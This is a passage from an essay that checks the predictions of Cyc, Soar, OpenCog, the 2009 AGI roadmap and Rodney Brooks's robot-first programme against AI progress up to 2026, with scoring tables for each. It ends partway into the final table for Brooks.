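Other people took Lenat's theory about knowledge seriously long after the deadline had passed. When Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that Lenat had gone on to waste his life on Cyc, Robin Hanson replied on the blog Overcoming Bias that the theory was quite plausible and that a critic should at least explain what was wrong with it. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, "wholeheartedly" agrees that useful AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world, but treats how best to encode and use that knowledge as a separate question.

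Language models eventually answered that question in a way Lenat had ruled out. In 1985 his group reasonably judged that an online encyclopedia would be "of little use", because the AI of the time could extract almost nothing from raw text. Ten years later Lenat made the stronger claim that statistics about words could not settle questions such as who "they" are in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", or in the same sentence with "advocated" in place of "feared". To answer, a reader has to know something about police and demonstrators.

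In 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, chose the right meaning in about 88% of a standard set of such puzzles, called Winograd schemas. Some of the puzzles had appeared in its training text, but it did only slightly worse on the others.

Another of Lenat's examples helps to explain the mistake. Someone writes that Huck rested his bare toes on the warm, rough, wooden "sock" and obviously means "dock". Lenat pointed out that "sock" and "toes" often occur together, so counting word pairs would favour the wrong answer. He was right about word pairs, but a transformer uses the whole preceding passage, and the word "wooden" makes "dock" more likely than "sock". Writers may leave common sense unstated, but it still affects which words they choose, and a large enough network can pick up much of it by learning to predict those words.

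Lenat and Feigenbaum had listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the field's wishful thoughts. They argued that a program with little initial knowledge would learn too slowly to be worth running. Language models do learn slowly, in the sense that they need a great deal of text. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need about 1,700 years to read GPT-3's training text. Lenat was probably right that learning from almost nothing takes an enormous amount of experience. He did not foresee that computers would become fast enough to make this practical, which is one reason Cyc became a standard example in the argument that hand-built knowledge loses to computation.

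### Whether symbolic tools have returned

In 2023, the year he died, Lenat published a reply with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. They argued that language models produce text that is plausible but not necessarily correct, and that trustworthy AI would also need explicit knowledge and reasoning that people can inspect step by step. Lenat envisaged a hybrid that would combine the strengths of language models and Cyc, as Digital Watch's *Limits of Rule-Based AI* also notes.

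Mathematics provides the best support for this view. By 2025 and 2026, language models were writing proofs in Lean, a language in which every statement and every step has an exact meaning. A separate program checks each step against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. It accepts only valid proofs, even if the model makes thousands of bad attempts. The checker is symbolic AI in the old sense, and it does what Lenat and Marcus said language models could not be trusted to do alone.

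Lean's main library, Mathlib, is something like a Cyc for mathematics. It contains more than 200,000 theorems, most of which volunteers formalised by hand, and new proofs build on them. Hand-written knowledge seems to have worked here partly because mathematicians agree on exact definitions. Everyday knowledge is full of exceptions, and Lenat and Feigenbaum themselves doubted that a large body of it could ever be made fully consistent.

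The division of labour is also very different from Cyc's. Cyc's logical system was meant to hold the knowledge and find the argument, with language understanding to come later. With Lean, the language model interprets the problem and looks for a proof, and the checker, which contains no everyday knowledge, only tests whether the proof is valid. A valid proof can still prove the wrong thing if the formal statement doesn't match what the person meant. Somebody has to check that match, because the logical rules can't settle it.

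An agent can also run a program, query a database or call a calculator, each of which follows explicit rules that people wrote. These tools help most where a result is easy to check. Proof checkers and software tests also supply rewards for reinforcement learning, so symbolic tools have probably contributed more to recent progress than their direct effect on exam scores suggests. But models acquired most of their common sense without a hand-written database, and no leading system is known to rely on Cyc or anything like it for everyday reasoning.

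Defenders of Cyc could argue that explicit knowledge would help with everyday matters, where models still make mistakes and no checker exists. They may be right, but nobody has shown this at scale, and after forty years the burden of proof is on them.

### How Cyc scores

| Question | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Source of progress | Broad knowledge was essential, but people did not have to write it down first | Partly right |
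| Order of abilities | Learning from text came before large-scale learning by trial and error, but the hand-coding stage proved unnecessary | Partly right |
| Resources | About ten times the estimated labour did not produce the crossover | Wrong |
| Date | No crossover came in 1994 or later | Wrong |
| Survival of parts | Proof checkers do a much narrower job than Cyc's reasoning system, and learned connection strengths replaced its store of common sense | Wrong |

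The first verdict is a little generous. Lenat and Feigenbaum were wrong that AI already had the methods it needed, since the transformer contributed so much, and they dismissed the growth in computing that made learning from text possible. But they were right that clever reasoning with little knowledge would not go far, which many of their colleagues did not accept at the time.

The plan misjudged the resources Cyc would need. By 1995, about 100 person-years, half the planned labour, had produced roughly 100,000 concepts and a million assertions. A frame corresponds roughly to a concept, so this was about a tenth of the planned frames. (Lenat called such counts a red herring, because Cyc could build a term like "liquid nitrogen" from terms it already had.) More seriously, the knowledge base grew to some 30 million assertions, and Cyc still did not start learning on its own. The overspending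 was less dramatic, because after inflation the $200 million spent over forty years was a good deal less than four times the $50 million planned in 1987.

The predicted date can be checked because Cyc, unlike Moravec's Apollo-sized computer, got the funding and the decade that its plan called for. But according to a magazine profile excerpted in Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable*, Lenat put the odds of success at only 10 to 20 percent at the start. A project with those odds can be worth trying when the goal is general AI, and its failure doesn't show that the odds were wrong.

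The 1987 paper was also fairly careful about how much confidence each claim deserved, and the claims held up in about the order it ranked them. It described the support as overwhelming for the Knowledge Principle, strong for the Breadth Hypothesis, moderate for the three-stage plan, and only suggestive for the claim that anyone could complete the plan before 2000.

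## Soar, OpenCog and the 2009 AGI roadmap

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought AI already had all the reasoning methods it needed. Allen Newell, who had attended the Dartmouth workshop, spent the 1980s working on how to fit such methods together. A chess program and a medical expert system each have their own memory and way of choosing what to do next, and joining them doesn't produce a machine that can learn a third task. Newell wanted one structure for every task, because people seem to use the same memory and attention for algebra as for cooking. If he was right, researchers who want general AI should work out which parts a mind needs and how to combine them.

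### One decision in Soar

Soar, which first ran in 1982, became one of the best-known cognitive architectures. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987), in *SOAR*, treat every task as a search from a starting state to a desired one, using operators that change one state into another. Their main example is the eight puzzle, which has eight numbered tiles and one gap on a three-by-three board. An operator slides a neighbouring tile into the gap. Suppose three tiles could move. Soar then works as follows:

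1. Working memory holds what Soar currently knows about the problem: the goal, the board and the moves under consideration. It consists of small three-part facts, roughly of the form (cell 5, contains, tile 3).
2. Long-term knowledge consists of production rules. Each has the form "if these facts are in working memory, add this one". All the rules whose conditions hold fire at once. Some propose the three moves, and others add preferences, such as a rule that rejects any move that would undo the last one.
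3. A fixed procedure then reads the preferences, which can only call a move acceptable, rejected, better, best, worse, worst or indifferent. If they single out one move, Soar makes it and starts the next cycle.
4. If they don't, Soar has reached an impasse. Here all three moves are acceptable and no rule favours any of them, so Soar sets up a subgoal of breaking the tie. As *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains, the new substate records the reason for the impasse and a link back to the original problem.
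5. Soar runs the same cycle inside the subgoal. It might try each move on a copy of the board and find that one of them puts tile 3 in its final place. That produces a preference for the move, which breaks the tie, and Soar deletes the subgoal.
6. Soar saves the result as a new rule, which is called chunking. The rule might be "if the gap is a tile's final place and the tile can move there, prefer that move". The next time this happens, there is no impasse.

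The new rule leaves out facts that the subgoal never used, such as the positions of the other tiles, so it applies to many boards. How general it is depends on how the programmer described the puzzle. If the programmer had stored each board as a single string of nine digits, each rule Soar learned would have applied to only one board.

In Soar, any difficult decision can lead to a subgoal, including a decision inside another subgoal. Laird and colleagues considered this their most novel idea, because the system creates goals when it lacks knowledge, so the programmer no longer has to list them in advance.

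### What Soar did, and what was missing

By 1987 the group had run Soar on 13 small puzzles and had partly rebuilt several larger programs in it. The largest was R1, an expert system of about 3,300 rules that configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. The Soar version did about a quarter of R1's job, which the group thought was enough to show that Soar could do the rest.

They also listed what Soar could not yet do: plan deliberately, take on a new task by itself, learn from reading or instruction, interact with an outside environment, or recover after learning a rule that was too general. They expected to add most of these abilities without major changes, which was probably too optimistic. According to *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), later versions gained reinforcement learning, a memory for events, a memory for facts and a system for spatial and visual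 information. The two new memories count as a major change because keeping all long-term knowledge in production rules had been one of the 1987 design's distinguishing features.

Soar proved useful in a large 1997 training exercise, where a version called TacAir-Soar flew simulated US military aircraft. That version relied on thousands of rules that people had written. Chunking, Soar's learning mechanism, makes a system faster at problems it can already solve, and some of that speedup carries over to similar problems, but it can't supply the description of a game's board or the list of legal moves. Soar was therefore limited by its need for hand-written knowledge, much as Cyc was, although Soar's designers had started from a different theory.

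### OpenCog and the hope for synergy

Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term "AGI", wanted a system with many learning and reasoning methods, whereas the 1987 version of Soar had one of each. He began work on a system called Novamente in 2001 and continued it from 2008 in OpenCog, an open-source project. OpenCog's full design is called CogPrime.

CogPrime is built around a shared network of knowledge, with nodes for things and ideas and links for the relations between them. Each link has a strength, which is roughly the probability that the relation holds, and a figure for how much evidence supports it. A second set of numbers records how important each item is at the moment. One component reasons with the links, another evolves small programs by keeping and varying the ones that perform best, and others look for patterns or shift importance between items.

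The reasoning component works with probabilities. Suppose 80% of the toys in a box are round, 90% of round things roll, 20% of all things are round and 30% of all things roll. To estimate how many of the toys roll, the component uses this formula, where *s* stands for strength:

s(toy→rolls) = s(toy→round) × s(round→rolls) + (1 − s(toy→round)) × [s(rolls) − s(round) × s(round→rolls)] ÷ (1 − s(round))

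The first product is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The fraction is the share of non-round things that roll, which is (0.3 − 0.18) ÷ 0.8 = 0.15. The 20% of toys that are not round add 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, for a total of 0.75. The formula assumes that toys roll about as often as other things of the same shape.

A single step like this is easy, but long chains are hard to search because the options multiply. If 100 inferences are possible at every step, there are 10 billion possible chains of five steps. Goertzel proposed what he called cognitive synergy, in which a method that gets stuck should get help from another. The program breeder might learn from past events which objects tend to roll and store that as new links, and the importance numbers might steer the reasoner towards them. If this cut the options at each step from 100 to 10, only 100,000 chains would remain. The New Atlantis (2009), reporting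 on one of Goertzel's talks, describes him wanting to put all the kinds of memory into one knowledge base and "let the nodes and links grow".

The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on the helper making good suggestions. A poor helper would fill the shared store with bad links, which every other method would then use. Goertzel has also argued that an integrated system may show few results until most of its parts work together. He may be right, but that makes the idea very hard to test on a small budget, because either a good design or a bad one could produce weak early results.

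The early results were weak. Goertzel (2007) estimated that Novamente was about 40 percent complete, with three people working on it full time. The software controlled a figure in a simulated world, where a human teacher played fetch with it or hid an object to test whether it remembered that the object still existed. Customers such as the US National Institutes of Health paid for pieces of the software, but none wanted to fund the rest. *From here to AGI* (Goertzel and Yu, 2014) still described architectures of this kind as partly implemented and inadequately tested. No leading AI system is known to use CogPrime's design.

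### Goertzel's dates

Unlike Soar's designers, Goertzel gave dates, and he gave a lot of them:

| When he said it | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Ten years, "if we really try" |
| Early 2007 | 2020 quite possible with a concerted funding effort; about 2012 for Novamente if it got enough money and everything went right |
| 2014, with Yu | A roadmap to human-level AI could be finished in a decade or less |
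| 2024 | Three to eight years |
| January 2026 | Possible in 2026, but more likely in 2027 or 2028 |

He also once gave a half-joking forecast of 8 December 2026, his sixtieth birthday. As of 5 December 2026, that date was still three days away.

The forecasts from 2006 and 2007 depended on funding that never came, so they were never tested. The New Atlantis reports that by 2009 Goertzel was joking that he had seven years left, which kept the original date but largely dropped the funding condition. The forecast he and Yu made in 2014 is the best one to score. It was wrong, though cautiously worded ("could potentially"), as the decade it named has passed.

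Goertzel's recent dates look more reasonable. Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'* presented his 2024 forecast as a bold claim, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that nearly all forecasters, including AI experts, underestimated progress over the following year and a half. Even if AGI arrives by 2028, as Goertzel forecast, it will probably come from a different approach than he expected. Goertzel (2026), in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, still doubts that scaling up language models will be enough and hopes instead for alternatives such as Hyperon, OpenCog's successor, which combines neural networks with logic and evolutionary learning.

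### The Knoxville workshop

In October 2009 Goertzel and Itamar Arel brought researchers to the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to agree on a roadmap. Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, written by one of the participants, says that nobody knew which parts of intelligence were essential, or whether intelligence rested on a few powerful principles or many tricks.

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) presents the result of the 2009 roadmap workshop. It starts from a list that John Laird of the Soar project had drawn up with Robert Wray. The list has eight characteristics of suitable agents, tasks and environments, such as a changing environment and other agents that affect the outcome. It also has twelve requirements for the system itself, including using large bodies of diverse knowledge, knowing about its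 own thinking, and learning a little at a time while it works. Laird and Wray had required a fixed structure for all tasks. The workshop replaced this with a rule that new tasks must not require reprogramming, and allowed the system to change its own structure.

The rule that a system should take on new tasks without being reprogrammed was a good test. IBM's Watson won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, but Adams and colleagues pointed out that moving it to insurance would have taken significant reprogramming, which they compared to performing brain surgery on a person for every new kind of task. GPT-3 could take on many new tasks from a few examples in its input. Language models still do badly on the requirement to learn while working, because although a model can keep notes, its connection strengths normally stay the same after training.

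For the map itself, the group borrowed from two psychologists. The vertical axis follows Jean Piaget's stages of child development:

- From birth to 2, infants learn to perceive, reach and grasp.
- From 2 to 6, children learn to use language and mental images.
- From 6 to adolescence, they learn basic logic and arithmetic.
- From adolescence, they reason about hypothetical cases.

The horizontal axis follows Lev Vygotsky, who stressed the role of other people and culture. It runs from speech that gradually turns into silent thought, through tasks a child can do only with help, to the use of cultural tools such as books and calculators. A newborn would be in the bottom left corner and an adult in the top right.

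The group placed seven scenarios on this map but did not set out a path between them. They decided that a roadmap did not need to order abilities, because existing projects pursued them in very different orders and any single order would favour some projects over others. Gruetzemacher and Paradice write more bluntly in *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI* that participants could not agree on a direction because each promoted the roadmap that suited their own system.

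### The seven scenarios in 2026

| Scenario | Task | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Learn many unfamiliar games from picture, sound and score | Partly met |
| Preschool | Show the abilities of a young child, in a robot or a virtual body | Partly met |
| Reading | Pass the reading tests of a grade school | Met |
| Story and scene comprehension | Turn a story into a film, and a film into words | Mostly met |
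| School | Learn alongside students in a high school class | Mostly met |
| Coffee | Make coffee in a stranger's house | Not met |
| Employment | Do most of the tasks that people do for pay | Not met |

Reading was the clearest success. The reading scenario includes picture books and asks the system to judge an author's purpose and spot misinformation, which was new to language researchers at the time. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 710 out of 800 on the reading and writing section of the SAT, a US university entrance exam. Later models also interpret pictures well.

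The school scenario allows some shortcuts. The agent appears as a figure in a virtual classroom, and software or even hidden staff can convert speech and gestures into symbols for it. There is no longer any doubt that AI can do the schoolwork, since AI systems reached the top level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. But the agent must also understand its classmates, who would rate it in surveys, and nobody seems to have tested this over a school year.

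For stories and scenes, models can summarise a video and generate one from a description. At the start of 2026, Goertzel noted that tools such as Google's Veo 3 produced convincing eight-second clips, and he expected longer ones within the year. Keeping a plot and its characters consistent is harder.

In the video game scenario, the system may use only what a player sees and hears, and the games must be unknown to its developers. In 2015 DeepMind published a program that came close to this scenario, learning 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. However, it had to learn each game from scratch, which took about 38 days of play. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in 2025, but it relied on software that read some of the game's internal data, which the workshop's rules forbid.

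The preschool tasks test both reasoning and movement. In one, Ben moves a ball to another box while Sam is out of the room, and the agent has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. Language models can answer such questions in text. In another, a teacher bends a robot into a position, and the robot must return to its normal stance and then repeat the position. Robots can do something like this, but no single system has shown a young child's whole range of abilities.

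The coffee scenario came from a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that a robot would ever manage it. The robot knocks, explains why it has come, finds the kitchen, works out how to use the equipment and serves coffee the way the householder likes it. It may ask questions but gets no physical help. Foresight Institute argues that this is hard to fake, because it would be cheaper to build a coffee maker into the robot than to program all the steps by hand. The company Physical Intelligence has shown robots doing parts of the test. In 2025 its robots tidied kitchens in homes that were not in their training data, and later one made espresso for hours at a fixed station. For 2026, Goertzel hoped only for robots that fetch things and open doors. No robot is known to have passed the whole test.

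Nils Nilsson, another early leader of the field, proposed the employment test, which the group adopted as its final goal. He wanted general systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. Even jobs done entirely on a computer have been difficult for AI agents. In October 2025 the best agent on the Remote Labor Index, a test made from real freelance projects, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Agents have improved a lot since then, but paid work also includes nursing, building and cooking, which no general system can take over yet.

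Adams and colleagues also suggested a rough measure of progress. A system that did well on tasks from half of their 14 areas of ability, in several scenarios, would count as very substantial progress, and one that covered 90% would be close to general AI. The leading models probably cover more than half. Physical action is the obvious gap, and whether to count motivation and emotion is debatable.

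### The order of a child's development

AI systems acquired the abilities at the top of Piaget's scale before some of those at the bottom. Children learn to grasp objects long before they can do algebra, but AI systems did well in high school mathematics before any robot could do a chore that, according to the workshop, most 10-year-olds can manage after a little practice.

The order was only partly reversed. Neural networks became good at recognising photographs in 2012, several years before they could write well, and they became good at mathematics later still. Adams and colleagues noted that deep learning researchers often expected perception and movement to come before language and reasoning, while researchers who worked with logic usually planned to start with language and reasoning. Perception did come first, as the deep learning researchers expected, but movement did not. The logic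 researchers were right that a system could make a lot of progress in language and reasoning without a body, but wrong to expect that progress to come from logic.

The workshop avoided a mistake by calling for work in all areas at once instead of choosing an order, since the only order on its map was that of a growing child. It was also right to let researchers temporarily skip perception and movement, or have people fill in for them. Language models succeeded by working only with text, although some people had argued that AI would need a body like a child's before anything else could follow.

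### A better guide than forecasts?

Gruetzemacher and Paradice wrote in 2019 that the roadmap had proved "a much better guide" to progress than forecasts had. They pointed to impressive advances in video games, reading and grade school tasks, which they counted as more than half of the roadmap, but admitted it was debatable how much of this was true progress.

Comparing the roadmap with forecasts is unfair to the forecasts. A forecast, such as those collected in a survey at the AGI-09 conference earlier that year, gives a date and can turn out wrong. The roadmap gave no dates, order or preferred method. Its seven scenarios were so broad that any progress in AI would improve performance on some of them, and a list of school subjects would have looked just as good in 2019.

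The 2009 roadmap gave a useful description of the goal, but it did not predict which approach would do best. It recommended working on many at once, so it would have been little help to a funder choosing between projects in 2010. It would have been more useful to a researcher choosing a test, because video games did become a major testing ground and the coffee test is still hard.

### Are language agents cognitive architectures after all?

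Defenders of cognitive architectures can fairly point out that the most useful AI systems of 2026 combine a language model with software that stores memories, runs tools, keeps a list of tasks and tries again after errors. This arrangement looks a lot like the designed set of cooperating parts that Newell and Goertzel wanted.

*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) tested the resemblance by comparing ten older architectures with dozens of modern systems. It compared mechanisms by what triggers them, what they change and whether the system behaves differently afterwards, rather than by labels such as "memory". Much of the old repertoire appears in the modern systems. For example, some agents change how they use their memory after seeing the results, and others turn successful actions into reusable skills. But modern developers often invented these mechanisms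 independently. Only one of the ten architectures has documented descendants among its closest modern counterparts. This is BDI, a design in which an agent commits to an intention until some condition releases it. The ratings are provisional and come from a single coder.

Modern systems match Soar only in part. One recognises types of tool error and chooses a remedy for each. Another can branch off, try something and go back. A third changes its later behavior after a failure. Fan and Lan found no system that follows Soar's whole sequence, in which a specific kind of impasse leads to a separate subproblem and then to a saved rule that applies only under the right conditions.

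Researchers have also tried combining Soar with language models. In *CogRec* (2025), a system that recommends products, Soar queries a language model when it reaches an impasse, and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to write Soar's rules from ordinary language. In both cases, the language model provides the knowledge that people used to write by hand, a task that had held Soar back.

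Resemblance doesn't show which part makes the system intelligent. One way to find out is to keep the surrounding software simple and change the model. In 2025 the developers of SWE-agent, a program that lets language models repair software, released a version of about 100 lines of code, with little more than a loop and a command line. With a strong model, it fixed about 65% of the bugs in a standard test. In 2023, more elaborate agents with planners and memory stores, such as AutoGPT, had often repeated steps without making progress on long tasks because the models of the time were too weak.

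Todd counts the software around the model among four drivers of recent progress, together with pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute. Without this software, a model could not run a program or remember last week's work. So today's agents are cognitive architectures in the loose sense that they have designed parts. But the architecture was supposed to produce general intelligence, and in these agents most of that intelligence comes from the trained model.

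Soar's chunking, which converts the result of a slow search into a quick response, has a better claim to have survived, although it reappeared as a training method. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, searched ahead for good moves and then trained its network to predict the moves the search had chosen, so that the next search started from better guesses. It needed millions of games and had no readable rules, whereas Soar could learn a rule from a single impasse.

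### How the three blueprints score

| Question | Soar | OpenCog | 2009 roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of progress | Wrong | Wrong | Made no claim |
| Order of abilities | Made no claim | Wrong | Made no claim |
| Resources | Made no claim | Made no claim | Made no claim |
| Date | Made no claim | Wrong | Made no claim |
| Survival of parts | Partly right | Wrong | Made no claim |

Soar and OpenCog were both built on the expectation that progress would come from a better arrangement of parts, but it came mostly from one kind of network that learned from far more data and computation. Goertzel deserves credit for guessing in 2007 that AGI by way of neuroscience would take until around 2040 and that computer science would probably get there sooner. So far, computer science is well ahead.

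OpenCog's plan put abilities in the wrong order. Goertzel wanted to raise an artificial baby that would start with playing fetch and finding hidden objects and work up to everything else. He said the project needed money and programmers but gave no figure for either, so there is no resource estimate to check.

Giving Soar partial credit for its components is generous. It earns that credit for its loop of choosing an action, applying it and looking at the result, and for the idea of turning slow search into quick responses. But the leading models have no counterpart to the production rules, which held all of Soar's long-term knowledge in 1987.

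## Rodney Brooks's plan to start with robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought nobody understood human intelligence well enough to divide it into the right parts, as Newell and Goertzel were trying to do. *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) imagines engineers of the 1890s who get a short ride in the cabin of a Boeing 747. Back home, they start copying the seats and windows, because that is what they saw. Brooks wanted to build complete but very simple creatures instead, beginning at about the level of an insect, and make them more capable step by step. He calls the underlying idea embodied intelligence, which Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarises as the view that true intelligence emerges from interaction with the physical world.

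### The argument from evolution

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks used the history of life as a guide to which abilities are difficult. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, so nearly nine-tenths of that history passed before insects existed. The immediate predecessors of the great apes appeared 18 million years ago, farming 19,000 years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Brooks concluded that the hard part is moving around in a changing world and sensing it well enough to survive, and that language, expert knowledge and reason must be "rather simple" once a creature can do that.

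He also thought that symbolic AI skipped the hard part, which is picking out what matters in the world. In a classic puzzle, a program has to work out how a monkey can reach some bananas, given a list of boxes, bananas and what is above what. The list doesn't help it decide whether the bananas are rotten. A person has already chosen these facts for the program, but a robot must choose for itself. Brooks therefore proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which is that an intelligent system must connect its representations to the world through sensors and motors. He thought a robot should also keep looking at the world instead of maintaining a description of it, because the world is always up to date and leaves nothing out.

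Brooks raised an objection to his own plan. Evolution sped up once symbols appeared, so perhaps symbols were the key invention and researchers could skip the slow early part. He replied that mobile robots built around symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones. That is a good reason not to control a robot with symbols, but it doesn't show that a system needs a robot before it can use symbols well. The time evolution took is also a doubtful measure of difficulty, because engineers can work toward language deliberately and evolution did not.

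### How the layers work

Brooks called his design the subsumption architecture. Each layer connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behavior. Engineers get the first layer working, leave it alone and add the next on top. His first robot, Allen, had sonar sensors and three layers. Here is how they would work with some invented distances:

1. **Avoid obstacles.** Each sonar echo counts as a push away from the object, with a strength of 1 divided by the square of the distance. A wall 1 metre to the north pushes south with strength 1, and a person 2 metres to the east pushes west with strength 0.25. The robot adds the pushes and rolls south and slightly west. A separate reflex stops it if something is right in front.
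2. **Wander.** About every 10 seconds, this layer picks a random direction, such as east with strength 1. It adds the pushes from the obstacles, which gives 0.75 east and 1 south, and this result replaces the first layer's steering command. The stopping reflex works as before.
3. **Explore.** This layer looks for a distant place and picks a heading towards it, which replaces the random one. Obstacles still push the robot off course, so the layer measures how far the wheels have really taken it and corrects the heading.

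If the person came within 1 metre, the push west would rise to 1 and cancel the movement east. The robot would seem to keep a polite distance, although it has no rule about people. Brooks hoped that increasingly complex behavior would emerge from simple parts in this way.

In later versions, a higher layer had to keep sending commands to keep overriding a lower one. If the commands stopped, the lower layer regained control after two ticks of the robot's clock, usually 0.08 seconds in total.

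### From insects to a two-year-old

The small robots worked surprisingly well. Herbert wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks, although its behavior modules never communicated with each other directly. One module drove the robot until its arm was in line with a can. The arm's modules started to search when they detected that the wheels had stopped, which was their only cue. The hand closed when anything broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could also hand Herbert a can. Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing 1 kilogram, walked over rough ground without any central model of its body. Toto could build a map in which each landmark had its own small behavior linked to its neighbors. A map is a representation by most people's standards, so Toto shows that Brooks objected mainly to central descriptions.

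In a 1990 paper, Brooks's list of unsolved problems included how to combine more than about a dozen behaviors and how to automate building them. His team designed every layer by hand, a bottleneck much like Cyc's. In a footnote, he explained that the work was completely unrelated to neural networks.

Brooks had planned to go from insects to an iguana, a cat and then possibly a human. Bryson (2006), who was a graduate student on the project, recalls in *The attentional spotlight* that he decided in 1992 to go straight to the intelligence of a two-year-old child. The result was Cog, a humanoid robot without legs. In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and Stein (1993) proposed a five-year project covering vision, hearing, skilled handling of objects and the beginnings of language. They expected the robot to learn to think by building on its bodily experiences. The philosopher Daniel Dennett,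 who was on the team, listed speech among its planned abilities in *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot*. His theory of consciousness describes many parallel processes that keep revising their own versions of events, and these were due to emerge on Cog by 1996. Bryson points out that the funding agency had required dates. Some of the team's goals were more modest, such as the six-month-old mentioned in *Joanna's Cog Page* (1995).

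By the end of the planned five years, Cog could move its eyes and arms under visual control. *The cog project* (1999) describes a robot with 21 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) and senses that included touch and balance. MIT News reported that when the researchers gave Cog a new head, the same software relearned how to flick its eyes towards an object, even though the mechanics were completely different. Cog learned from its body, but its abilities fell far short of a two-year-old's. Bryson wrote in 2006 that the project had not come close to what the team had hoped to do with Dennett's ideas.

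Bryson attributes this to how little memory subsumption allowed. A module could record little more than which of a few preset states it was in. But interpreting camera images takes a great deal of stored knowledge, and even a two-year-old is still forming categories from masses of unsorted experience. This explanation seems right, and it fits what happened later, when neural networks came to recognise objects by storing what they learned from millions of pictures.

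### Harder, but not first

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This claim about difficulty became known as Moravec's paradox. Brooks, also crediting Moravec, made a further claim about what must come first. He held that mobility, sharp vision and survival skills are a necessary basis for true intelligence. The two claims are easily confused, but they have fared very differently.

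The claim about difficulty has mostly held up, at least for movement. Spinney reports in *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward* that Brooks's goals around 2005 were a toddler's ability to recognise objects and a six-year-old's manual dexterity. Neural networks made rapid progress on the first goal after 2012 by learning from photographs, without a body. The second goal is still a long way off.

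The claim about order was wrong, because AI systems became good at language and mathematics before household chores. Alan Turing had suggested a better order in 1948. According to one of Brooks's 2018 essays, Turing thought the sensors and motors of the day might not be good enough, so he proposed starting with games and cryptography, and to a lesser extent translation and mathematics.

Language came first partly because people had already written so much text, while nobody had a comparable record of what hands feel and do. People with bodies wrote that text, and language models probably get some of their common sense from human experience of the physical world. A defender of Brooks could fairly say that bodies came first in that sense. But the models benefit from that experience without having bodies, which is not what Brooks told researchers to expect.

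### Robots that start from language models

Robotics companies now often reverse the order Brooks proposed. They take a model already trained on text and pictures and train it further on recordings of robots, so that it produces movements as well as words. An early example of these vision-language-action models, Google DeepMind's RT-2 from 2023, succeeded in 62% of trials in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor. Knowledge from the web helped it choose the right object but did not teach it new movements.

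The robots that tidied unfamiliar kitchens in 2025 used a model of this kind, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence. Its training included only about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing household tasks. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as different kinds of robots and the web.

These results are impressive for so little data, but the robots are still unreliable. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams had a simulated robot attempt 50 long household tasks. The winning entry was built on π0.5 and scored 26%, even with credit for partly finished tasks.

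Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, doubts that more of the same training will fix this and argues that companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while much of the training data consists of video and recorded motions. He draws on his 1991 distinction between situated systems, which respond to what is happening around them, and embodied systems, which also have bodies whose actions change what they sense. He thinks today's training methods ignore forces and inertia, and so treat robots like characters in a video game.

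Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, although it may improve a lot by then. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from July 2026, he still knew of no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around the steps and clutter of almost any US home. He has founded several robotics companies, one of which has sold 55 million cleaning robots, so he knows the problem well but is not a neutral judge of his competitors. His doubts about hands are plausible, but they are much narrower than his original claim about intelligence.

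### Does general AI need a body?

*Intelligence without Robots*, a 1993 reply to Brooks, argued that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, even for people who wanted to study complete agents in real environments. It suggested using operating systems and databases instead, partly because experiments with software are cheaper. This was a very good prediction, since today's coding agents work in such environments, where they can try again thousands of times without breaking anything.

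In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I*, Brooks (2018) set a useful test of what systems without bodies lack. A Google program had correctly captioned a photograph of young people playing Frisbee, but Brooks pointed out that it could not answer questions about how far a person can throw a Frisbee, whether a person can eat one, or whether a three-month-old can play. He was right about that program, but language models now answer such questions easily without any physical experience of a Frisbee.

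Some evidence suggests that bodies help people think. Robohub's *why intelligence requires both body and brain* describes research on experienced Tetris players, who rotate the pieces on the screen to see where they fit because this is faster than imagining the rotation. But an agent that runs a piece of code instead of predicting its output does something similar, so the advantage may come from being able to act on something outside oneself, with or without a body.

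Brooks also complains that language models lack an ongoing existence. In his 2026 scorecard he writes that they need some memory of past events, and probably continuous updating of the model, to keep up with daily changes in the world. This is a real weakness, but a robot body would not fix it, and software without a body could have such a memory. Whether general AI eventually needs a body depends on the definition. A system that must do most paid jobs will have to control some kind of body, but it can learn language and mathematics first.

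### How Brooks scores

| Question | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
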